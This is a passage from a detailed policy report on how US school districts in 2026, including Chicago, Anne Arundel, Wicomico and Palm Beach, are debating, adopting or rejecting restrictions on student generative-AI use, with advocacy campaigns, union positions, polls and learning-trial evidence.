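Two New Mexico districts had already objected to Amira that summer for a different reason, student privacy. The state required schools to use the program for reading assessments. Santa Fe's superintendent, Christine Griffin, announced on 30 July that the district would pause it until the state's education department gave directions on privacy (Robbins, 2026, *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*). Los Alamos refused to use it.

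## Which districts are still deciding, and which have decided against a ban?

By the end of August 2026, 12 of the 21 members of Chicago's school board had committed to a three-year moratorium on generative AI, according to Illinois Families for Public Schools' *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting*. That would be a majority, but the count is the parent group's own. The group published it two days before the announcements in New York and Los Angeles. Three months later, the board had not adopted a moratorium.

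### The Chicago pledge

Illinois Families for Public Schools lobbies for stronger protection of student privacy. In July it began asking candidates for the school board to sign a "Pledge to Protect Human-Centered Education". Chicago was about to elect its whole board for the first time, and the group's head, Cassie Creswell, wanted to use the campaign to get firm commitments. The group's scorecard, Illinois Families for Public Schools' *CPS Board Candidates*, lists what signers promised to do:

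- Pause generative AI in the Chicago Public Schools (CPS) for three years, and write a policy with public input before any use resumes.
- Appoint a chief privacy officer who reports to the district's chief executive.
- Limit screen time in every grade, and give children no individual devices before third grade.
- Stop collecting face scans, fingerprints and voiceprints, except where a disabled student's IEP or 504 plan requires them.

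The moratorium would be stricter than New York's or Los Angeles's because it would last three years instead of one and cover high schools. It would also apply to educators, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools*, whereas both other cities let teachers keep using AI. Chalkbeat describes the third promise as an end to school screen time before third grade, but the scorecard's wording is narrower and would still allow a teacher to show a video to the whole class.

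The pledge on biometric data would affect Amira, the reading program that Baltimore County is phasing out, because it records children's speech. Many Chicago elementary schools use Amira. Chalkbeat reports that the group wants to stop schools from collecting these recordings, so the pledge could lead to Amira's removal whether or not it counts as generative AI. The district told Chalkbeat that Amira had shown promising results as a supplement to ordinary teaching.

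Creswell and a fellow board member of the group, Jen Jones, presented the pledge to the sitting school board on 27 August. Jones said the current members did not have to leave it to their successors. Creswell focused on the privacy officer, which she said was the only one of the four promises that would need new money. Illinois has for more than five years required districts to sign and post an agreement with any company that receives student data, but Creswell said about two-thirds of the products in Chicago's database had none listed. She also said the district's AI guidebook did not mention SchooLinks, an app that its maker advertises as having embedded AI agents. If she is right, Chicago could not enforce a moratorium on embedded AI until it had done the kind of inventory that Fairfax County ordered.

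### Who signed, and who declined

Chalkbeat counted 23 signers among 45 candidates in early September. The group's scorecard later listed 24 signers, one refusal and 21 candidates who had not responded.

Some of those 21 had told reporters they would not sign the pledge. Victor Henderson, a candidate for board president, refused because he worried that it would hamper students' knowledge of the technology, according to Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits*. He wanted the district to move carefully while still preparing children for "the world they are entering."

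Ellen Rosenfeld, who was running unopposed in district 4B, told Chalkbeat that she shared many of the group's concerns. But she was uncomfortable signing a sweeping, multiyear commitment and unsure how much authority the board had to impose such a policy. Fairfax County's board had already imposed one that July, although a board's powers depend on state law.

At least one signer had reservations about a complete ban. Debby Pope, a retired educator on the sitting board, signed because she feared that AI would weaken students' writing and their ability to spot misinformation. But she told Chalkbeat she worried that an outright ban could make it harder to teach students about a technology they already use. Her position would fit New York's high school policy, which requires AI lessons, at least as well as it fits a three-year pause.

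Creswell told Axios that CPS was "on the verge" of putting a chatbot on every high school student's Chromebook. CPS spokesperson Mary Ann Fergus called the campaign's claims "inaccurate and highly misleading" and said the district was not installing chatbots for high schoolers.

CPS told Chalkbeat that it had considered giving high school students access to Google's Gemini after a small group of educators tested it, but put the idea on hold in May because teachers wanted schools to be ready and staff to be trained first. Jones said the reversal came the week before the August board meeting and called it "messy" and "confusing". Both accounts could be right if CPS shelved the plan in May but did not make that clear until August.

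CPS also defended its general approach, telling Chalkbeat that it "embraces AI's potential to enhance learning" and noting that the state's new AI guidelines cite the district's guidebook as a model. Over the summer, high school students designed a Student Voice AI Council and drafted a "Student AI Playbook" for the district.

### The November election

Jessica Biggs, a former Chicago teacher and principal already on the school board, won its presidency on 3 November. She had signed the pledge on 7 August. She took nearly half the vote against Henderson and Hilario Dominguez, a teachers' union organizer who had also signed it, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board election results are coming in* (2026). Henderson had about 17% when Biggs declared victory.

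More than $10 million went into the board races, and much of the fight was over the influence of the Chicago Teachers Union, so the election was hardly a vote on AI. The results for individual seats are a better guide to what the new board might do. *Chicago School Board Election Results* (Kelleher, 2026), an article in the newsletter Board Rule, listed winners and leaders early the next morning. The table compares 13 of the 21 seats with the scorecard and, for Che Smith, with Axios's report that he had signed.

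| Position on 4 November | Signed the pledge | Had not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Won | Jessica Biggs (president), Claudia Peralta (1B), Ebony DeBerry (2A), Debby Pope (2B), Norma Rios-Sierra (3A), Karen Zaccor (4A), Che Smith (10A) | Margie Luczak (1A), Ellen Rosenfeld (4B), LaPamela Williams (5A) |
| Led a close race | Jason Dones (3B), Michilla Blaise (5B) | Isaiah White (6A) |

At least seven signers won, and nine did if Dones and Blaise kept their leads. Dones led by only 0.3 percentage points. Anusha Thotakura, another signer, trailed White by one point. If nine signers won, the pledge would need only two more supporters among the eight members who hold other seats to reach a nominal majority of 11.

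Luczak and Williams each beat an incumbent who had signed, but there is little reason to think AI decided those races. Kelleher reports that Luczak outspent her opponent by about six to one and Williams by about nine to one.

The union's setback does not necessarily hurt the moratorium. Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026) reported that groups opposed to the union's influence were on course for a thin majority. But Axios had reported that some candidates without the union's backing, including Biggs and Smith, signed the pledge, as did most union-backed candidates. Supporters of a moratorium could therefore form a majority with members from both sides of the board's usual division.

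From January, Biggs will have a full vote, unlike the current president, who votes only to break ties. The president also sets the board's agenda, but AI may not be near the top of it. Biggs's profile in WTTW News' *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago’s First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education* (2026) emphasizes a multi-year financial plan and public goals for reading and math through 2nd grade. The district is short of money, which could make a new executive post for privacy harder to approve than a moratorium.

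The new board takes over in January 2027, and Chalkbeat dates the end of mayoral control to the 15th.

### What Chicago had done by December

At a meeting of the outgoing board's Student Success Committee on 3 December, Zaccor, who had signed the pledge, asked for an update. The district's chief information officer promised a filter to remove AI summaries from Google Search. Kelleher (2026), in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*, reports that the district was also working with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts, on a policy to bring to the board. The district gave no update on a moratorium.

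Parents also wanted to know how much time their children were spending on screens. Jennifer Toure told the committee that her young children had casually mentioned watching TV at school or doing a lesson there from Khan Academy, an online learning site. She asked whether she should adjust their screen time at home. The district's chief executive, Macquline King, said the district would have to work with its "labor partners" on how to tell parents, and promised to follow up.

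Twelve board members, a majority, had signed the pledge by August, but the board had not voted by December. That is a reason not to treat the pledge as a forecast. Some members may have understood it as a promise for the next term, since the group had asked them to sign as candidates. Others may share Pope's reservations.

Chicago administrators may already have gone further than the board. CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account* reports that the district was blocking generative AI tools on student accounts while Google threatened to cut off search for schools that disabled its AI. Seminera (2026), in *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine*, reports that the dispute brought protesters to Google's Chicago office in November.

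It is unclear when Chicago began blocking student accounts, which products the block covers, and whether it was a new decision or continued a policy of not giving students access. This report therefore does not count Chicago as following either city, though its block could resemble the one in Los Angeles, which administrators also imposed without a board vote.

A moratorium from the new board would meet the conditions on timing and scope. It would take more evidence to show that the members had New York or Los Angeles in mind, because the group had drafted its demand for a moratorium by July. Los Angeles did influence the campaign in one respect. In August, Jones cited its new screen-time policy to show how quickly a board could act, but the Los Angeles block on AI was not yet public.

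### Anne Arundel County and Baltimore City

Anne Arundel County, Maryland, had a draft AI policy by October, but it didn't settle how far to restrict students' use. The draft directed the district to set "expectations, conditions and limitations" for that use, according to *Anne Arundel parents, teachers urge school board to restrict AI* (Calefati, 2026). That wording could lead to a ban through 8th grade or to a list of approved chatbots. Parents and teachers urged the school board to choose restrictions, and one parent questioned why the district was "rushing to embrace AI blindly."

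The board discussed the draft in the week of the deadline under Maryland's new law on school AI policies, the Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act. Richard Kincaid, an assistant state superintendent, told WBOC, a television station in Salisbury, that districts had to approve their policies by 22 October. (That is later than the September deadline suggested by the county association's blog, and means that Frederick County voted for its ban with about two weeks to spare.)

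Anne Arundel was still undecided in mid-November. Its superintendent, Mark Bedell, had pledged to listen to families before making recommendations, and he had not yet made any. Calefati reports that Bedell organized a series of community meetings, including one in November at Southern High School in Harwood, and that parents were divided over whether to ban AI or embrace it. The October testimony had leaned towards restrictions, but people who speak at board meetings often want something changed, and Bedell's meetings may have reached a wider group.

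The campaign in Baltimore City was at an earlier stage. On 1 December, The Banner reported that parents and teachers had joined a national push to ban AI in schools and hoped to influence changes to the city's technology policy. They belong to Schools Beyond Screens, whose Los Angeles members had asked for a moratorium there. Lee Krempel, a teacher featured in the coverage, already requires pen and paper for many assignments in his 12th-grade English classes at Frederick Douglass High School, and tells students what research has found about relying too heavily on AI.

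Baltimore City's district had already agreed to limit screens for its youngest children. The campaigners had not yet persuaded it to ban AI, which would be a much larger step, especially in high schools.

The school board in Norwalk, Connecticut, heard similar demands on 15 September, less than two weeks after the New York announcement. *Norwalk parents demand AI, screen time overhaul at school board meeting* (Smith, 2026) reports that "parent after parent" raised concerns about screens and AI. For *What Baltimore County school board candidates think about AI in classrooms*, Griffith (2026) asked candidates in contested races for their positions before the November election.

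### Districts that kept student use

Wicomico County, on Maryland's Eastern Shore, had to write a policy under the same state law as Frederick County but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. "We're not looking to ban AI," Brian Raygor, the district's chief finance and operations officer, told WBOC in the summer. He said a ban would probably be impossible and that the district wanted to encourage ethical and educational use.

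Whether Raygor is right depends on what a ban is meant to achieve, since Los Angeles has at least blocked AI tools on district laptops.

Under Wicomico's draft, students would cite AI as they would any other source. A committee of staff responsible for instruction, technology, and student and family services would review tools and decide how students could use them. It would also have to define where acceptable help ends and cheating begins. The board agreed to move the draft towards a formal vote, scheduled for 11 August.

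Neighboring Worcester County had started work on its own policy about two years earlier. Its students use MagicSchool, which lets teachers control when the AI is available and read students' exchanges with it. Teachers in Frederick had been unable to turn off Gemini. Caleb Wilson, Worcester's AI coordinator, said students could use the AI to outline an essay, check grammar or get feedback, but not to avoid thinking hard about an assignment. Worcester also reviews its approved digital tools every year, so it can drop a product without rewriting the policy.

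Kincaid told WBOC that the state insists on student privacy, data security and human oversight but lets districts choose their own tools. By October, Frederick had a ban and Worcester had a supervised chatbot, which is good evidence that a state requirement to have an AI policy does not by itself push districts towards restriction.

Palm Beach County, Florida, left more of the decision to teachers. On 15 April 2026, its school board approved a policy that lets teachers limit or prohibit AI on any assignment, according to *Palm Beach County schools adopt limits for artificial intelligence use* (Washington, 2026). Students may not use AI on standardized tests without a documented exception, and they must acknowledge AI use in schoolwork as the teacher directs. The policy also prohibits deceptive or malicious deepfakes and bars students and staff from entering confidential information into unauthorized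 AI tools.

District staff presented the policy as an extension of existing rules. "We are not reinventing the wheel," they told the board in their presentation, because the student code of conduct already covered academic dishonesty. A student who breaks those rules can get a zero on the assignment, and repeated violations can lead to suspension. The district disciplines students after misuse, whereas Los Angeles uses a filter to prevent access.

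Employees in Palm Beach may use only software that a district committee has approved. For students, the policy is looser than a typical approved-tools policy because it focuses on how they use AI and disclose that use. Students are also due to receive age-appropriate training every year.

In Arizona, the news from New York and Los Angeles prompted a defense of student AI use, mainly from the state and university advisers. Doug Nick, a spokesperson for the state education department, told the Phoenix television station ABC15 that the department supported AI and saw value in it for tutoring and in classrooms. The department does not decide for districts, which largely set their own policies.

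Michelle Watt, who directs the Arizona AI Alliance at Northern Arizona University, said some districts had started out strict and loosened their rules once they found a suitable tool, while others had started out permissive and tightened them. Her colleague LeeAnn Lindsey warned that students would use AI "underground", without guidance, if schools did not allow it and teach them to use it responsibly. Their comments show that some people who advise schools oppose bans, but neither named a district that had considered New York's policy and rejected it.

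Wicomico, Worcester and Palm Beach had all chosen their approach before 2 September. Their officials were willing to keep allowing students to use AI in a year when other districts were restricting it, but that does not show that they had considered New York's moratorium and rejected it.

### Out of 13,000 districts

The clearest bans, moratoriums and grade limits were in six of the country's roughly 13,000 school districts: New York City, Los Angeles, Fairfax County, Frederick County, Littleton and Haddonfield. There are surely others, but even if the true number were a hundred times higher, fewer than one district in 20 would have such a restriction.

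Counting districts understates the number of students affected. New York's moratorium and the Los Angeles block together cover nearly a million children, while many American districts have only a few schools. A single vote in Chicago could affect far more students than votes in a dozen small towns.

Washington reports that relatively few districts had any AI policy in November 2025, when Palm Beach staff presented their plans, and that the list was growing by April. Maryland's law will add to that number. But the number of districts with a policy doesn't show how many restrict student use. Frederick and Worcester would both be counted, although Worcester's students can use a chatbot in class and Frederick's generally cannot. To measure restrictions, researchers would have to ask which grades can open generative AI on a school device, and for what purposes.

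## Who is pressing school boards to act, and how does a restriction spread?

Schools Beyond Screens began in 2025 with fewer than a dozen parents in the Los Angeles school district. By spring 2026 it had thousands of parents and educators across the country, according to Axios' *Classrooms lean into analog learning in the AI era* (2026). It is now the most visible link between campaigns in different cities, though New York's campaign developed separately.

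### The campaigns for a pause

The Los Angeles parents first complained about video games and social media in class. Some also objected to an AI app that fourth graders had to use to make portraits of Pippi Longstocking, the storybook schoolgirl. Parents told reporters for The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026) that the app produced sexualized images. The group won limits on screen time and then asked for a moratorium on AI.

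Lila Byock's group got a restriction on 2 September and did not publicly complain about it. Byock, the group's founder, told K-12 Dive that the two cities' decisions showed people could "reclaim US public schools from corporate influence." But AI was never the group's only target. Two weeks later, parent advocates called AI bans a good step and said they also wanted limits on screen time and YouTube, as Klein reported in *Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash'* (2026).

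In New York, the AI Moratorium Coalition (AIM) formed in the fall of 2025. *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance* (2026), published by the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, lists that group among the members, along with Class Size Matters, Climate Families NYC and the technology group of the city's Democratic Socialists of America. Mayor Mamdani, who runs the city's schools, is a longtime member of the Democratic Socialists. Campaigners in most districts have no such tie to the person who runs their schools.

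AIM wanted a two-year moratorium in every grade. Haimson first addressed the petition to Mamdani when he was mayor-elect, in *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, so the demand predates the March draft that angered many parents. The petition eventually drew more than 4,000 signatures, according to MORE-UFT, a caucus of New York teachers in the coalition.

AIM's members were mostly pleased with the September policy, but they told Mills Rodrigo that they still objected to the high school pilots, the loose limits on staff use and the lack of metrics for judging AI tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, wanted more restrictions in high school because teenagers may use chatbots as free therapy. However, New York's policy already bans companion chatbots in high schools, and a teenager who confides in ChatGPT at night is probably using a phone that school filters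 don't cover.

Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces (PACES) belongs to AIM. Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn, founded it because she could not find basic information about AI in her children's schools. Clancy's *A Week Inside* describes the campaign during the last week of April 2026. On Monday, the chancellor dropped a plan for an AI-themed high school. On Wednesday, people testified against AI for seven hours before the Panel for Educational Policy, and the campaign defeated a contract for a vendor that promoted AI-powered learning for young children. Soon afterwards, Samuels invited the coalition to a meeting.

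Clancy advises parents elsewhere to find out where decisions are made and to be there when they happen. Most school boards, for example, vote on contracts in public. She was less happy with the result in September and complained that high schoolers in the pilots would be "guinea pigs for big tech", as Klein reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (2026).

Fairplay, a national nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, asks for the longest pause. In April it called for five years without generative AI for students from preschool through 12th grade. According to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say*, 120 organizations and 142 experts backed the call. Clancy helped write the statement.

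In its *Statement on NYC Public Schools AI Policy* (2026), Fairplay objected that New York's policy had too many exceptions, would end too soon and ignored racial bias and environmental harm. A day later it praised Los Angeles for "doing exactly what it should do", although the Los Angeles moratorium is no longer than New York's. Scope evidently mattered more to Fairplay than duration.

The Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, which includes Schools Beyond Screens, focuses on what families can do without waiting for the school board. It offers about 20 guides and templates, including one for asking to opt a child out of classroom technology, according to Zeale's *Safe tech advocates release guides to help parents protect children*. Its co-founder Nicki Petrossi told Axios in *AI backlash comes to the classroom* that "you won't find a parent who's not concerned about this." Neither source mentions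 the coalition objecting to either city's policy.

### Critics of the restrictions

Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise called New York's moratorium a "knee-jerk reaction" to fears about AI, though he spoke before the full details were out. He told Klein that children from middle- and upper-income families would learn to use AI at home and poor children would fall behind. Superintendent Carvalho made much the same argument when Los Angeles reconsidered its ChatGPT block in 2023.

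New York's campaigners also talk about fairness, but they fear a different outcome. Clancy cites the neuroscientist Kaliris Salas-Ramirez, who argued that white families have the power to keep their children away from classroom AI while Black and brown children have to use it. Both descriptions could be true at once, but the two sides disagree over whether classroom AI helps the children who use it.

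Janice Jackson, a former head of the Chicago schools, warned that sweeping bans could take useful tools away from English learners and students with disabilities. She also told Axios that it was too early to judge any of the policies. Richard Culatta, who heads the education-technology association ISTE, told Education Week in June that no research supports using every classroom technology all the time and no evidence supports removing it entirely.

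The National Parents Union had a different complaint. Its president, Keri Rodrigues, told Klein that the city had promised parents a say and then presented them with a finished policy. Her criticism is partly fair, because New York took public comments on a draft in the spring but then threw out that draft's rules for students. She objected to how the city made the policy and how little detail it gave, which doesn't mean she opposes restrictions. AIM also wants a more democratic process. The problem extends beyond New York. Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm*, which draws on interviews with researchers, parent advocates and district leaders, concludes that schools have not meaningfully involved most parents in decisions about AI.

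### Where the teachers' unions stand

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has 1.8 million members, wants student-facing AI out of elementary schools. Its president, Randi Weingarten, set out the position on 27 May 2026, and it remains the union's latest known plan. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*, reports that the AFT would also:

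- ban companion chatbots for students under 16;
- end screen use before 3rd grade, including online tests, unless there is a compelling reason such as a disability;
- allow AI in secondary school only when a teacher supervises.

This is closer to Fairfax County's policy than to New York's, which covers middle school, or to the Los Angeles block. Weingarten said she was "not calling for a ban on AI or a bonfire of Chromebooks." The AFT also runs a $23 million teacher-training academy with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. She said the companies had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum but had been slower to accept the union's safety and privacy standards.

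We found no position on the September restrictions from the other large national union, the National Education Association. One of its state affiliates, the Iowa Education Association, backed a bill to limit digital instruction in elementary schools to 60 minutes a day, according to Education Week's *Welcome to the 'Funky' Politics of the Tech in Schools Debate* (2026).

MORE-UFT, which helped lead the moratorium campaign, is only one caucus within the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the union that represents New York City's teachers. The union does not share the caucus's demand for a two-year moratorium.

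Unions can also restrict technology through their contracts. The St. Paul, Minnesota, union recently got language on AI into its contract, and Weingarten expected the subject to arise in "virtually every contract negotiation" this year. In Melrose, Massachusetts, teachers are bargaining to make paper the default for tests and reading assignments, according to NEPC, an education-policy center. A restriction won this way could spread from one local to another without a parent campaign, but neither example is a ban on student AI use.

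### What teachers and parents tell pollsters

Teachers worry about AI, but the available polls give little evidence of whether they want it banned. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Axios cited in September 2026, 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, 54% said it makes critical thinking harder to build, and 57% said it makes it harder to know what students have learned. More than half said their school had given them no guidance. A teacher who gave all of these answers could want either a ban or better training. Axios does not give the poll's sample size.

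Campaigners also cite a 2024 Pew survey in which 25% of teachers said AI does more harm than good in the classroom and 6% said it does more good than harm, as reported by ParentMap. The other 69% gave neither answer, and the survey is too old to describe classrooms in late 2026.

There is less evidence about parents. A third of parents in one poll gave their child's school an A for having a clear policy on technology and AI, Education Week reported in June. Rodrigues said parents wanted both safety rules and children who were "ready for the future." School boards mostly hear from parents who come to meetings, and they cannot learn from this poll how many of the others would support a moratorium.

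### Five ways a restriction could travel

Schools Beyond Screens invites parents anywhere to start a chapter, and has members organizing in Chicago, San Diego, Baltimore and the Washington region. Two days after the September announcements, Illinois Families for Public Schools published *NY & LA limit screentime, genAI in schools*, a post headed "what about Chicago?" that promoted the Chicago chapter's petition.

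The Washington-area petition for a moratorium began on 4 July, two months before New York City or Los Angeles acted, so it could not have been imitating their restrictions, according to the dates in Moderately MOCO's *DMV coalition launches petition seeking moratorium on AI use in schools*. The Montgomery County, Maryland, chapter that joined it grew out of a parent-teacher association's technology committee, so a new chapter can be an old local group with a new name. Having a chapter does not guarantee a ban. Axios' *Some San Diego parents are pushing schools to further limit screens* (2026) described parents trying to bring the Los Angeles campaign to San Diego, but that district's rules still let students use approved AI apps.

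Campaigners also learn from each other without sharing an organization. In *How parents convinced Los Angeles school board to limit screen time*, an episode of the New York podcast Talk Out of School, Haimson interviewed Brody about how the Los Angeles parents had won their screen-time vote. This shows that the two campaigns were in contact, but not that officials in either city copied those in the other.

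Fairplay made the most direct appeal for other districts to copy Los Angeles, writing in *Welcoming LA Schools' Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026) that "there is no reason why other districts can't do the same." The Chicago pledge also took its screen-time demand partly from Los Angeles.

Other ready-made texts propose different policies. Moms for Liberty's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education*, a template from the conservative parents' group, would require a parent's written consent before a student could use AI for schoolwork. It doesn't mention New York City or Los Angeles. The policy is not a ban, though a teacher with permission slips from only half the class might well drop an AI lesson. ISTE and the website GreatSchools ask schools, in a rival pledge, to write clear technology policies and train teachers, according to Education Week. No board is known to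 have adopted any of these texts.

**Board elections.** Chicago is again the clearest case, because campaigners there used the news from New York and Los Angeles to press candidates two months before the vote. No candidate is known to have mentioned New York or Los Angeles, either in Chicago or in Baltimore County, where Griffith asked candidates about AI in October.

**Press coverage.** News of the two bans reached Maryland officials quickly. On 10 September, Conduit Street, the blog of the state's association of counties, relayed Stateline's article in *Two Largest School Districts In the US Banned AI In Classrooms* (2026). Frederick County voted for its ban four weeks later, but no reported remark by its board members mentions New York or Los Angeles.

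The blog also overstated the trend. Sequeira had written that districts in five other states "blocked or limited" tools such as ChatGPT and that some allowed approved platforms, but the blog's summary described those districts as having "put other bans in place." A board member who read only the summary could easily think that bans were already common.

**Shared suppliers.** When a company changes a product for New York, its other customers may get the change too. Officials named the reading program Amira among the products that New York's moratorium would affect, and Baltimore County began phasing out Amira that November. But Griffith links the phase-out to parents' complaints about screen time, and no Baltimore County official is on record as citing New York. Even if a supplier removed its AI for every customer, that would not show that other school boards had chosen to follow New York.

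So far, chapters and pledges have spread the demand for a moratorium much further than the policy has spread. Campaigners readily cite New York and Los Angeles, but there is no evidence yet that a board member has cited them and then voted for a restriction.

### The cellphone precedent

In 2023, Florida passed the first statewide law restricting cellphones in schools. By late May 2026, at least 38 states had restricted or banned them, according to an Education Week count that Sparks cites. ParentMap lists 23 states with laws that ban phones during the school day. David Monahan, Fairplay's campaign director, told ParentMap that the phone bans gave the AI campaign its momentum by showing that organized parents could win.

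Phone restrictions passed in both Republican and Democratic states, and the push against classroom technology has similarly drawn support from New York's socialists and Utah's Republican legislature, as Klein points out.

School phone rules spread widely because state legislatures required or encouraged them, so districts did not have to copy each other. Legislatures had moved more slowly on classroom screens. Fortune's *Parents want tech banned from schools* (2026) reports that by mid-May 2026, at least 14 states had proposed limits on screen time and four had passed them. A screen-time limit does not necessarily restrict AI.

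AI is also harder to remove than phones. A phone belongs to the student, and a teacher can see it and take it away. Generative AI may be inside software that the district chose, paid for and trained teachers to use, and students can still use it for homework after school. Teachers also saw the effect of phone bans quickly. Weingarten said they reported livelier hallways and lunchrooms. A year without chatbots may improve students' writing, but that would be less visible, and a board that wants to see New York's results first may have to wait for the city's review in April 2027.

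## What arguments and evidence do school boards weigh?

School boards that vote before New York's review in April 2027 must rely on research from elsewhere. In a Stanford University review updated in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 studies strong enough to show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Of these, 42 tested AI that students use themselves. Most of the new studies took place in colleges, and only five of the new ones on student use were in American schools.

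### Do students hand their thinking to the machine?

When Frederick County's board banned student AI in October, one member worried that it could shortcut learning. The best-known evidence for that worry comes from a randomized trial in math classes at a high school in Turkey in fall 2023, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial included nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, in about 50 classrooms, and ran for four 90-minute sessions. Some students practiced with an ordinary version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints and withheld the answer, and some without AI. They all then took an exam without AI.

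Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on the exam. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more, but did about as well on the exam as those without AI, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. The students who used AI also overestimated how much they were learning, Knowledge at Wharton reported.

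The trial covered six hours of practice in one subject at one school, with a model from 2023. But it measured what students could do once they no longer had the AI, which is what most parents and teachers care about.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, both times without AI. (A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.)

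One likely explanation is that the two groups used AI differently. The Middlebury students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things. Only 9% of the AI users used it mainly to do the work for them, and these students' essays lost their advantage a week later, when they had to write without help. That 9% was probably fewer than ten people, and the students chose how to use the AI, so the comparison is weak. Middlebury students who know that their pay depends on a test also have more reason to study than a 12-year-old doing a worksheet.

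Walker and colleagues similarly conclude from the whole literature that AI looks more promising when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use reliably improves learning.

### Tutors that withhold answers

If the harm comes from students copying answers, a school could buy a chatbot that doesn't give them. Khanmigo, from the nonprofit Khan Academy, responds with hints and questions instead.

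In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two grades whose struggling math students would use the program in their daily remedial sessions. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and software. The program raised math scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what would be expected from earlier research on Khan Academy practice without AI.

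Nearly all students tried the tutor, but in the second year the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a math question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student but that most students didn't use it as a tutor.

Khan Academy emphasizes a larger estimate from the same trial, 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of participation, and notes that the comparison group also used educational software. This is a fair argument for the exercises and chatbot together, but it doesn't show that the chatbot added anything. A board needs to know whether it did if the district can keep the exercises and switch off the AI.

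A companion trial, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, came closer to isolating the AI's effect. Oreopoulos and other researchers gave some Hamilton County middle schoolers AI hints during math practice and gave others the same software without the hints. The hints slowed students down, and a week later those students had learned no more overall than the others. The hints helped on one practiced item, but only when students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on.

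Withholding answers may not be what makes an AI tutor effective. In another trial that Walker and colleagues reviewed, American college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer with an explanation than from one that started with encouragement and hints. The AI wrote those hints, whereas teachers wrote the guidance used by the successful tutor in Turkey. A board that approves a product because it "doesn't give answers" therefore knows fairly little about whether students will learn from it.

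### Is 8th grade the right place for the line?

New York's restrictions stopped at 8th grade, Fairfax County's stopped at the end of elementary school, and Frederick County's included high school. The trials provide little evidence for choosing among these cutoffs. The table gives the main results by age. The results from Sierra Leone and England, and those for 6th grade, come from a review by Walker and colleagues.

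| Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 1-5, two US districts | AI reading tutor with and without a human helper | No difference in reading scores; no group without AI |
| Grade 6, 25 US schools | AI reading and writing program against usual English lessons | Higher state test scores; students not randomly assigned |
| Grades 6-8, Tennessee | Khan Academy with Khanmigo against usual remedial math | Small gain, similar to Khan Academy without AI |
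| Grades 6-8, Tennessee | Math practice with and without AI hints | No overall gain a week later |
| Grades 7-8, Sierra Leone | Math lessons with Google's Gemini against usual lessons | Gain of 0.26 standard deviations |
| Ages 14-15, England | Studying a text with a chatbot against taking notes | Note-takers understood and remembered more |
| Grades 9-11, Turkey | Ordinary GPT-4 and a tutoring version against no AI | 17% lower exam score with ordinary GPT-4; no clear difference with the tutor |
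| Undergraduates, Vermont | ChatGPT allowed against forbidden | Gains of 0.28 and, a week later, 0.21 standard deviations |

The clearest evidence of harm comes from grades 9 to 11, which New York's moratorium doesn't cover. The middle school results range from no effect to a moderate gain. But the middle schoolers mostly used supervised products designed for lessons, while the Turkish students who did badly had an ordinary chatbot, so the results don't show that chatbots are safer for 12-year-olds than for 16-year-olds. New York's high school pilots, which use approved products and have weekly time limits, look more like the middle school trials.

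The Sierra Leone result is the most encouraging for AI in the middle grades. In the eight-week trial of 1,423 students, those assigned to use Gemini worked in pairs on goals their teachers had set, then discussed the work as a class. The trial tested this way of organizing lessons as much as the chatbot, so a district could not reproduce it simply by unblocking Gemini. Google, which makes Gemini, helped run the study.

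There is almost no research on general chatbots in elementary school. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues studied an AI reading tutor in two districts in *Access is Not Enough* (2026). Among children assigned to use it alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used it. Average use was two to five minutes a week, though the provider recommends 30. A human helper increased average use by only one to four minutes. Robinson cautioned in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that this doesn't necessarily mean AI tutoring fails, since the children never got close to the intended amount.

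A board can still reasonably defend a limit for young children by arguing that they need to learn to read and write first, or that the company should have to show a benefit. But these are judgments about who should bear the burden of proof, and no trial has identified 8th grade as the point where the risk changes.

### What evaluations of Amira found

The reading program Amira is supported by much more evidence than most AI products for young children, though the results are mixed. New York included Amira in its moratorium, and Baltimore County was phasing it out by November.

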